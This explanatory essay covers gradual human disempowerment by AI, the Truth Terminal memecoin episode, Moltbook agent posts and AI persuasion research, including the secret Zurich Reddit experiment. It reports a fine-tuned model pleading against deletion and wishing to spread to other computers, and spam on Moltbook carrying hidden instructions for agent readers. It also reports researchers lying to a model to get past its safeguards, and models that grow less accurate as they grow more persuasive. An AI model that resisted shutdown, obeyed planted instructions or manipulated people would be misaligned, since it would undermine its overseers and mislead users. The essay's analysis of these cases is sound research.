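Advertisers pay for human attention because people have money to spend. If people lose their wages, the platform has less reason to favor human accounts over AI ones, so an economic problem becomes a cultural one. Kulveit and colleagues expect many such links. A firm that grows rich by replacing its staff with AI can pay for more lobbyists. If its AI also supplies much of the public's news, voters may come to see limits on AI as old-fashioned, and politicians will have little to gain by proposing them.

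People have often used one system to correct another, as when voters made governments limit factory working hours. Kulveit thinks many people rely on this too easily. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, he compares such discussions to a shell game, in which the hard part of the problem always seems to be under a different cup. For example, people might expect the state to protect workers from the market and public opinion to restrain the state, even though AI may be weakening people's influence over all three at once.

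In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson asks why the three systems would not keep one another in check instead, since they start out serving people fairly well. The best answer is competition, because a firm or country that holds back loses ground immediately, while the harm from going ahead comes later and falls on everyone. Davidson accepts that competition could push people to hand too much over to AI, but thinks the result would be disastrous only if that AI were badly aligned.

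### Why leaving might not work

In Heylighen's comparison with a market, the global brain answers to its users, and Principia Cybernetica Web says it would cease to exist if they stopped using it. But threatening to leave gives people power only if the network would lose something it needs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, counts the ability to stop doing the work, along with strikes, votes and rebellion, among people's main forms of leverage, and expects it to disappear.

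In the ranking example, if all the people leave while AI accounts supply 10% of the engagement, the platform's activity falls from 1,000 to 100. If AI accounts supply 90%, activity falls only to 900, and the rumour's lead grows from 140 to 180. In that second case, leaving would neither stop the platform nor improve it, and people would lose their remaining influence.

However, a platform needs revenue as well as engagement, and one full of AI accounts with no human customers would soon go bankrupt today. Users' ability to leave would lose all its force only if someone else paid for the network, such as companies whose AI agents used it to trade with one another. The case against Heylighen's safeguard therefore depends on the argument about the economy as well as the one about culture.

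People might also become unable to leave. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this with two linked equations, one for people's capability and one for how much they delegate to AI. The more they delegate, the less they practise, and past a critical threshold the decline reinforces itself and becomes irreversible. The paper estimates the rate at which people lose a skill as

β = −ln(1 − decline) / t

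where t is the time over which the decline took place. If doctors lost 20% of a skill in three months, for example, β would be about 0.074 a month, and at that rate they would lose half of it in a little over nine months. The threshold is a property of the model, and the paper itself calls for randomised trials to measure how quickly skills really fade. A hospital could also make its doctors practise without AI, much as airlines train pilots to fly by hand.

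### Property, votes and law

Davidson argues that people would keep a great deal of power even if their labour became worthless. Some would own the companies and the AI systems and receive the profits. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give people the money. Because people would have most of the world's money, they would also decide which cultural products sold. He expects wealth and power to become extremely concentrated, but he sees little reason why everyone, even presidents and the heads of AI companies, would lose out. He guesses that everyone losing out despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

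Kulveit replied that property and taxes depend on a state that enforces them, so people who lived on dividends would rely more on a state that needed them less. Davidson objected that property already depends completely on the state. Another participant pointed out that someone who loses her savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

Kulveit also doubts that formal power ensures real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say over the taxes or how the money is spent. A critic answered that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and Parliament's supporters later overthrew James II. The example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that rulers lose power without noticing.

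Kulveit argued that culture shapes what people want to buy, so whoever makes most of the culture also shapes demand. A participant in the same discussion thought volume might matter less than this implies. If groups that favour people paid for only 1% of AI-made content, their articles and videos could still be about as engaging as everyone else's, and people might prefer them. This is a fair criticism of the ranking example too, because readers can look beyond the top post, though the ranking still makes the report harder to find.

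If Davidson is right, some people will keep their power. That does little to support Heylighen's claim that everyone who takes part in the global brain controls it, because the claim would be false if only a small group of owners had control.

Matthew Barnett, responding to Kulveit's 2025 post about the paper, asked whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad. The aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret it. But aristocrats could still work for a living if they lost their estates. People whose work had no value would have nothing to fall back on if those in charge stopped respecting their rights.

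### Assistants that take people's side

AI could also strengthen people's influence. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests, and that truthful advisers would warn leaders about to lose control. He adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a serious mistake. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend work on AI delegates that could speak for people where events move too fast for them.

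Much depends on whom the AI serves. Kulveit expects a government's AI to be aligned with the institution, so officials would approve its decisions without really making them. If it obeyed one politician instead, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. A personal AI delegate avoids both problems, provided people want one that tells them the truth.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give some reason to doubt this. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might lead users to false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that ought to reflect their values. Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. A few people who had sent AI-written messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Even the most common type of severe case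 occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

But in conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users gave those conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The increase may only reflect a change in who submitted ratings, but the high ratings are harder to dismiss. A company that trains its assistant to earn approval may produce one that users like but that weakens their judgement. Such an assistant would be very different from the delegate Davidson has in mind.

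### Whether there is time to correct it

Davidson thinks that a gradual process is easier to correct than a sudden takeover, because people can watch it happen, learn how it works and use AI to respond. He would therefore leave much of the work until the process is under way. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that people may see the danger and go ahead anyway. A ruler might agree to let an AI take over in a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then, and rivals who refused such a bargain could fall behind.

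Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory includes plenty of feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, such as resistance. People also react to what they expect. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can ruin a sound one by withdrawing their money, and people who believe AI will make them powerless may organise against it long before it does. Jedlička therefore expects conflicts, reversals and different outcomes in different countries.

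This makes a smooth, unopposed decline unlikely. But people resist mostly through strikes, boycotts, protests and votes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect these kinds of influence to weaken. Resistance would work best early, while employers and governments still needed the people resisting, which is an argument against Davidson's advice to wait.

### Measuring influence

To correct the process in time, people need to know how far it has gone. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of popular content that AI produces, and the complexity of new laws, which indicates whether people can still understand them, among other measures. *Tracking AI Influence*, a small website, has begun to collect such figures. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that how much AI people use reveals little about how much power they have. For example,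 a programmer whose AI writes all her code may have more control over what she builds than she did before.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) measure who can settle a decision. They call a group a decisive coalition if its members can determine the outcome together, and a minimal one if it needs every member to do so. They track how these coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

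Suppose five people run a hospital board by majority vote. Any three can settle a question, so there are 10 minimal coalitions, all human. If the hospital adds four AI members with votes, a majority becomes five out of nine, and only one of the 126 minimal coalitions is all human. The people still hold most of the seats, but they can decide without AI only if all five agree, while the four AI members need just one person to join them.

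AI can also gain influence by replacing people on the board or by choosing which options the board sees. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux told Homeland Security Newswire that control of the options would be practically invisible, because people would never learn what the AI had left out. He suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks one AI handles.

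A falling number of overrides could mean that officials have stopped checking or that the AI now makes fewer mistakes. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests giving officials some recommendations that they ought to reject, which can help distinguish the two. An inspector might slip 20 plainly wrong decisions into the 1,000 that a benefits office reviews each week. If the staff catch 18, they are still exercising judgement, but if they catch only two, they are approving decisions without really checking them. A reader pointed out that this test would miss failures with institutional causes, such as an official who sees the mistake but says nothing for fear of liability.

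## Truth Terminal: an AI account with human backers

Truth Terminal is an account on X whose posts come from an AI model built by Andy Ayrey, a web designer and artist in New Zealand. In 2024 the account asked for money, received $50,000 from a famous investor and promoted a joke cryptocurrency whose market value soon passed a billion dollars. People acted at every step, and many of them had something to gain. Some observers still saw the episode as an early case of an AI gaining resources by persuading people, the kind of power-seeking that Heylighen considers unlikely.

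### How Ayrey made the model

In March 2024 Ayrey set two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talking to each other and published the conversations on a website, Infinite Backrooms. *Truth Terminal a reconstruction of events*, a timeline with links to the original posts, reports that he told them to let their imagination run free and promised to step in if things became dangerous, though he never did. The site collected 9,000 conversations, according to Blake Dodge's *Slop World* in Pirate Wires. In one, the two Claudes invented a religion about "goatse", an obscene image notorious on early internet forums. Ayrey picked out the conversations on this theme and, with help from another copy of Claude, drafted a paper about religions made by AI.

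He then fine-tuned a version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, by training it further on the paper and about 500 of the strangest conversations. Ayrey had wanted the model to imitate him in conversations with Claude, but a coding error filled the data with exchanges in which he had pushed Claude into refusing something. The resulting model sounded like a crude, attention-seeking teenager. It wrote to him that it did not want to be deleted and wanted to get onto other computers.

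The model's focus on goatse therefore had several sources. Claude wrote the religion, Ayrey chose it from thousands of conversations and trained a model on it, and his mistake supplied the tone. A model trained on hundreds of such texts will write about the subject whether or not it wants anything. Similarly, Truth Terminal's pleas against deletion are weak evidence that it wants to survive, because people have written many stories about machines that fear being switched off.

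### From a joke to a billion dollars

The account began posting on 17 June 2024 and first mentioned goatse on 8 July, in reply to a user whose question contained a vulgar phrase. From then on, it described its purpose as promoting a "Goatse Singularity". *Truth Terminal a reconstruction of events* compares the account to a sleeper agent, an AI that hides a behaviour until something triggers it. Ayrey's choice of training texts is a simpler explanation, because a question close to the subject would be enough to prompt a model trained on so much goatse material.

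That same week the account attracted Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Information reports that it had only a few dozen followers before he found it. Andreessen and the account negotiated in public. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the account refused to be bought, so Andreessen suggested a grant and asked what it needed. It asked for its own computer, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". The Daily Dot reports that it also requested a stipend for its creator. The account would take the money only if it could continue to "make fart jokes, write poetry and think about the goatse singularity".

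When Andreessen asked where to send the money, the model invented a Bitcoin address. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, an undated Argentine column, reports that Ayrey quickly created a real wallet and corrected the post; otherwise the money would have been lost. Andreessen sent about 0.866 bitcoin. In ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), a translated transcript of his podcast, he admits that he was in effect sending the money to Ayrey. The account then paid Ayrey $1,000 of the money to build it a tool for making images.

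The account had talked about launching a cryptocurrency since July but had no way to create one. At 10:11 pm on 10 October, it posted about an imaginary species, Goatseus Maximus. Sixty-six minutes later, a user pointed it to a new memecoin with nearly the same name, GOAT. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency with no use beyond the joke it refers to. At 1:16 am, Ayrey asked the account whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any, and the account endorsed it 12 minutes later. Andreessen said that GOAT was worth $300 million within four days. Its value peaked at $1.3 billion, and Fartcoin, another coin inspired by the account, reached $2.4 billion in January 2025.

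These figures are market capitalisations, the latest price multiplied by the number of coins. If someone issues a million coins and sells one for $2, their market capitalisation is $2 million, although only $2 has changed hands. A billion-dollar market capitalisation therefore doesn't mean that an AI, or anyone else, has a billion dollars to spend.

### Where people could have broken the loop

The model's posts stated an aim, people acted on it because they found it funny or hoped to profit, and their replies became part of the model's input for later posts.

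| Step | Who acted | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The model drafts posts | The model, on a system Ayrey ran | Ayrey |
| A post appears | Ayrey, who reviewed the drafts | Ayrey, or X by suspending the account |
| The account gets $50,000 | Andreessen, with a wallet from Ayrey | Either of them |
| GOAT comes into existence | An anonymous developer | The developer |
| The account endorses GOAT | The model, after Ayrey's question | Ayrey or X |
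| The price rises | Thousands of traders | No single trader, though exchanges could refuse to list the coin |
| Replies reach the model | Followers | Ayrey, by filtering them |

Ayrey could have stopped the account at almost any time, but he had much less power over the coin. Once traders owned GOAT, they could keep buying and selling it even if he deleted the model. Meta could do little about the account or the coin, because it had already released Llama for anyone to run.

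Ayrey has said more than once that the model wrote all the posts itself, including in a statement reported in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He also told reporters in July 2024 that he checked posts before they went out, and told Dodge that he would not let it publish some of them. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said that he chose among continuations of the model's text and steered towards novel ones.

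A person who only selects among an AI's drafts can still strongly influence what gets published. Suppose the model writes ten drafts for each post, and each draft has a 5% chance of mentioning a coin. Someone who picks a draft at random will publish a coin post 5% of the time, but someone who picks a coin draft whenever there is one will do so about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In either case, the person could truthfully say that the AI wrote every word. There is no evidence that Ayrey selected for coins, but readers can't tell from the published posts alone how much of the account's character was his. Releasing the drafts he rejected would help. If coins were as common in those drafts as in the published posts, his selection had little to do with the promotion.

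The endorsement raises the same difficulty. The linked posts show that Ayrey asked about GOAT 12 minutes before the account hyped it, although The Information wrote that he hadn't prompted it. He didn't tell the model to endorse the coin, and a follower had already brought it up, so the model might have endorsed it without his question. But Ayrey also controlled the wallet and could have kept the answer off X.

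Followers could steer the account too. Dodge reports that it once posted about a token after someone threatened to throw Truth Terminal into a bathtub with a microwave. On 21 October it briefly endorsed a coin called Russell, whose price rose 30% within hours. Ayrey eventually added a filter that reduced the account's exchanges about cryptocurrency.

### Whose aim did the money serve?

The model's stated aim explains some of what happened. The model promoted its religion for months, and the first $1,000 paid for a tool to make more of its memes. Ayrey's aims explain other parts. He wanted to study how ideas spread through AI and people, and the account gave him a large audience for this. He also gained financially, at least on paper, because people had given him 1.25 million GOAT, worth around $450,000 at the price of about 36 cents that Coinlive reported when he announced a foundation for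 the account. He said he had not traded since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the model worked for that to be fair.

Most of the money came from traders seeking profit. People made thousands of coins in the account's honour and sent many of them to its wallet, hoping it would mention the coins. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* describes the account as turning into a game for "degens", slang for reckless crypto traders. The wallet held almost two million GOAT, worth about $700,000 at the same price. That was less than 2% of the $43 million at which CryptoRank valued all of its more than 500 tokens. Most of the rest came from people advertising other coins, and selling those coins would have destroyed much of their value.

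By the test of recovery, profit also looks more like the group's goal than the Goatse Singularity does. When one coin lost its novelty, traders turned to another, whether or not it had anything to do with the religion. But the group had no procedure for choosing an aim, and its members often wanted different things, so it was closer to a market than to a company.

Still, the model's words changed what people did. Ayrey told CIP that the model's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf. Andreessen recalled that the model imagined it had an external brain with a Bitcoin wallet, and that Ayrey then started building one. A model could therefore gain real equipment by producing an appealing fiction, if someone wanted to make it true. This could happen whether or not the model had plans or desires.

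### Guardians for an AI

*Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that Ayrey found, after a review, that he was legally responsible for the account's wallet and intellectual property. In January 2025 he announced a foundation to hold both, which can also hire staff and buy computer chips for the AI. In one of the foundation's first large transactions, Ayrey and a financial committee sold some of the Fartcoin privately to avoid upsetting the market, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). MDZ later put the AI's earnings at $66 million and said that it could not legally spend any of the money. Even if that is true of the AI itself, people can evidently sell its coins for it.

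Ayrey describes the foundation as a temporary guardianship and wants Truth Terminal to become a sovereign entity that answers only to itself. Meanwhile, CoinGape reports, he has assembled a council of "highly ethical humans" to serve as its agents, advocates and training data. Those roles conflict, because a guardian is supposed to carry out the ward's wishes and these guardians also help to form them. Ayrey's research company, Upward Spiral, trains the model on friendlier material, and the model now repeatedly offers to give him all its memecoin money. A court would be suspicious if a child's guardian reported such an offer, since the guardian would gain from a wish he may have helped to form.

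As long as the foundation holds the wallets, identifiable people can refuse a purchase or shut the model down. They would lose that control if the AI became fully independent, paying for its own computers and answering to nobody, even if its posts stayed the same.

### Moltbook

Truth Terminal was a single account with one known operator. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026, invited millions of AI agents to join, while people could only watch. Agents posted about their own consciousness, and some observers wondered whether AI had reached a "liftoff" moment.

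The number of agents on the site is a poor measure of how many took part. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows a homepage listing more than 2.8 million agents but only a little over 1.5 million posts. Even if no agent posted twice, over a million had never started a discussion, though some may have commented. Agents did not have to name a human operator, so the homepage could not show how many people were behind them. In February the security company Wiz found an exposed database that listed about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 each. Attention was even more concentrated, with the top tenth of posts receiving almost 97% of the upvotes in a study summarised in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026).

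People had at least three ways to influence the interaction on Moltbook, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no human users take part in it, which is how the site was supposed to work. They wrote the files that set each agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and they could tell an agent what to post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) also found that some people got past the checks meant to keep humans out and flooded the site with spam, including posts with hidden instructions for any agent that read them.

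*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) looked for the second kind of influence in the timing of posts. An agent left alone wakes on a schedule, whereas a person intervenes at odd hours. The study used the coefficient of variation,

CoV = σ / μ

where μ is the average gap between an agent's posts and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. An agent that posts every four hours has a CoV of 0. If its gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still four hours, but the CoV is about 1.3, which suggests that someone is intervening. An outage provided a check. It forced agents to log in again, and those with regular timing had to wait until their operators noticed, so the outage affected them differently from agents that people were actively running.

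The study traced the posts about AI consciousness to accounts with clear signs of human involvement. This is good evidence against a spontaneous awakening, but posting times can mislead in both directions. An owner can write "argue that you are conscious" in an agent's file once and leave the agent to post on schedule. Many agents work as assistants or programmers outside Moltbook, so one that posts irregularly might have been busy.

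Agents that seemed to run on their own were much less sociable than the excitement about Moltbook suggested. They almost never reciprocated when another agent commented on their posts, and reciprocity was 23 times lower than in human social networks. Discussions started by people drew more replies at first but faded faster. Each further level of reply kept about 30% of the previous level's activity, compared with 38% in discussions started by agents (half-lives of 0.58 and 0.72 levels). *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) concludes that the site was either a thin imitation of human exchange or a form of social life very unlike it.

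However, feedback did affect the agents. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that their posts then drifted away from the personalities their owners had written. An owner's instructions don't fully determine what an agent later does, even if no one else is deliberately steering it. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, so a corporate owner now also has influence over the site.

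Observers of both cases gave the AI credit for things people had done. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, call the account autonomous, although Andreessen knew that Ayrey had built its wallet and received the money. On Moltbook, readers mistook prompted posts for the agents' own thoughts. The AIs did contribute, since Ayrey could not have written Truth Terminal's thousands of posts so easily himself, and agents on Moltbook changed in ways their owners had not specified. But upvotes from other agents are free and can't buy anything, whereas Truth Terminal got its resources from people who had money and expected amusement or profit in return. It could hold those resources only because a person opened the wallet.

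## The Reddit experiment: undisclosed AI in a debate forum

On Moltbook, some people slipped into a forum meant for AI agents. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers did the reverse on the discussion site Reddit. They posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a forum that bans undisclosed AI, to test whether the comments would change people's minds. Members learned of the experiment only in April 2025.

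### How the forum marks a changed mind

The forum has almost four million members. A member posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the opinion, and if a reply leads the poster to reconsider, the poster awards it a delta, written Δ.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unsigned draft, gives the example of a poster who thinks teachers should earn more if their subject is short of staff. Another member replies that unequal pay would breed resentment between colleagues, and the poster awards the reply a delta for raising factors they had ignored. The poster may still support the idea, since a delta can mark a small revision as well as a complete change of mind.

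### What the researchers did

The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team, revealed the experiment in *META* (2025). They listed 13 accounts that were still active and said that Reddit had already removed others.

For each new post, a program first checked that a model could answer it without knowing about events after 2023. It then assigned the post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, and the models used these guesses in their replies. In the "community aligned" condition, the reply came from a version of OpenAI's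 GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments awarded deltas. The models wrote 16 drafts for each post, and an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and each winning comment appeared after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

In some comments, the accounts invented a life story, posing as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The researchers also misled the model that profiled the posters. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they told it that the users had given informed consent, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. A model cannot check such a statement, so its developer's safeguards offer limited protection against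 a user who lies.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI comments did three to six times as well as human members' comments. The personalised ones would have ranked above 99% of the members who had commented at least 30 times in the year before the experiment. But the intervals for the personalised and generic comments overlap almost completely, so the study gives no good evidence that profiling the posters helped.

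### What the deltas can show

The researchers assigned posts at random to three kinds of AI comment but had no comparable group of human-written comments, so the experiment is much better for comparing the AI conditions with one another than for comparing AI with people. Each AI comment was chosen from 16 drafts, while a member may write a single reply quickly. The AI could also invent relevant personal experience, which an honest member would not do. People hired to write 16 drafts and make up biographies might have done well too.

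The draft addresses two simpler objections by limiting its human baseline to direct replies, because only these must challenge the poster, and by checking that its results hold after allowing for how soon each comment appeared. But it can't rule out that some of the "human" comments also came from AI, as The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) points out.

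The draft also leaves out posts that were later deleted, which removes 583 of the 1,061 posts the AI commented on. If people who kept their opinion were more likely to delete the post, the rates in the table are too high. The remaining 478 posts yielded about 70 deltas, so the overall rate would be 6.6% if the deleted posts had yielded none. That would still be more than twice the human rate, and it is probably too low, since the total of 137 deltas suggests that some of the deleted posts yielded them too.

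Even an accurate count of deltas would be little evidence of lasting belief, because nobody asked the posters a month later what they thought. The researchers also didn't measure how many other people read the comments, or whether those readers changed their minds. People who post in r/changemyview have asked for counterarguments, so they are probably easier to persuade than people arguing about the same subject elsewhere.

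The draft reports that no member complained that the comments might come from AI. However, the moderators had to reassure members that a forum rule didn't stop them from discussing the fake accounts, so some may have had suspicions they couldn't voice there. Reddit's systems had caught many of the accounts, but apparently nobody realised they belonged to one experiment.

### How it ended

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee found the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers told neither the moderators nor the members, and broke the forum's rules. The moderators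 also say that the researchers had planned to use values-based arguments and switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting the committee again.

In March 2025 the researchers told the moderators about the experiment and were surprised by their negative reaction. The moderators complained to the university, requested an apology and asked it to advise against publication. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. But it judged the risks minimal and the findings important, and said that suppressing them would be disproportionate.

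The moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it deeply wrong, announced that Reddit had banned all the accounts and said it would send the researchers formal legal demands. By the next day the researchers had decided not to publish. They apologised, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they permanently stopped using the data. They have remained anonymous, and one of them told a colleague they were receiving dozens of death threats. Without a full paper or the data, other researchers can't properly check the results.

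### The argument about consent

The researchers argued that the study needed secrecy because propagandists don't label their accounts, so a realistic test requires people who don't know they are reading AI. They also said that members of this forum want to hear arguments against their views, and that they had checked every comment. In a reply to the moderators, quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they called the study low-risk and said its benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

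Critics say that research needs consent even when the risk is low. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025) that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers must inform them of even small risks. The posters had agreed to hear arguments from other members, not to let a program infer their ethnicity from old comments. Checking each comment also can't reveal how it affects its reader. For example, a rape survivor might have confided in an account that claimed the same experience.

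Researchers who study online communities were especially harsh. The Atlantic's headline quotes Amy Bruckman of Georgia Tech. In 2012, Facebook had altered what users saw for a week to test the effect on their mood, and Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado thought the Reddit experiment was worse because it felt much more personal. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether members will still trust that they are talking to people, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. The experiment added to the deception its researchers were warning about, even if, as a defender could argue, members' trust was already misplaced because AI could pass unnoticed.

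There were other ways to study the question. The moderators mention that OpenAI tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum. That method disturbs nobody, but it can't show whether the original poster would have awarded a delta.

Disclosure might also have disrupted the study less than the researchers feared. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some were told that an AI had written them, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by nearly 10 percentage points on average, with no meaningful difference between the groups. *Just the Facts* (2026) likewise found that telling people an AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. Preparing people can help them resist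 AI political persuasion, though, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found.

These participants had agreed to read or talk to AI, but the members of r/changemyview had not. The subreddit's moderators say they would have refused permission, so asking would probably have prevented the study. The researchers therefore had a practical reason for secrecy, but a likely refusal does not ethically justify failing to ask.

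### Who had control

While the experiment ran, only the researchers could understand, redirect and stop it. They chose its goal, wrote the instructions and approved the comments. The ethics committee knew the original plan, but its decisions are not binding. The moderators could have removed the comments and Reddit could have banned the accounts, but neither knew about the experiment. The posters could stop replying or refuse to award a delta, but they couldn't choose whether to argue with an AI because they didn't know they were doing so.

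Once the researchers revealed themselves, the moderators could complain to the university and lock the comments. Within days of the moderators telling the members, Reddit banned the accounts and the researchers gave up publication, which the university had declined to ask them to do. All of this depended on the researchers' disclosure, and someone who runs a coordinated group of AI accounts for profit or propaganda has no reason to tell the moderators afterwards.

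### What paid experiments found

Controlled experiments measure AI's persuasiveness better, because researchers can assign conversations at random and record opinions before and after. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The participants then talked to one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The preprint reports 76,977 participants and 707 issues. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives the number of people as more than 42,000, presumably because some took part more than once.

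The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. With its help, a model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Persuasion therefore does not require an expensive model, so it is harder to control through the large AI companies.

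Facts persuaded people more than psychological techniques did. Models told to provide information shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added just 0.4 points on average, which is consistent with the small difference between the personalised and generic comments on Reddit.

But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When GPT-4o concentrated on information, 62% of its claims were accurate according to fact-checks, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would have an effect of 15.9 points, with 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A participant would have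 heard between six and seven false claims instead of about one. Models that make many claims apparently get more of them wrong. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up was no more effective, so a more accurate model might persuade just as well.

Similar effects appeared during election campaigns. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) tested chatbots that argued for leading candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that the chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris, and opposition voters in the other two countries by up to 10 points. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour as well as opinions.

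In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, which the Reddit experiment didn't do. Across 18,978 conversations, AI competed with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, some of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points, and ordinary people moved them 4.7. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and ordinary people by 8.2. Coaching the debaters didn't close the gap, but when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage came largely from making about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12.

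In that experiment AI was less than three times as persuasive as ordinary people, whereas on Reddit its personalised comments did more than six times as well. Part of the difference may arise because a poster either awards a delta or doesn't, regardless of the exact size of the shift in their view. Suppose that human comments move posters 5 points on average and AI comments 13, that individual shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and that a poster awards a delta for a shift of more than 24 points. About 3% of human comments and 14% of AI comments would then earn a delta. The AI's average effect would be 2.6 times as large, but its comments would earn deltas nearly five times as often.

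### From a paid study to an open forum

The participants in these experiments had a reason to keep reading, but forum users can scroll past a long comment. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Users who do read the comment may also see replies that contradict it. And a forum comment is closer to a single message than to a conversation, and in the 2025 experiments conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages.

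Figures from the 2026 American midterm campaigns suggest how much attention matters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent over 3 million text messages, and that about 35,000 of them, a little over 1%, led to conversations between voters and its AI. If each conversation moved a voter by 10 points, the average shift per text sent would be only about 0.1 points. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid to reach people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is too small to transform an election.

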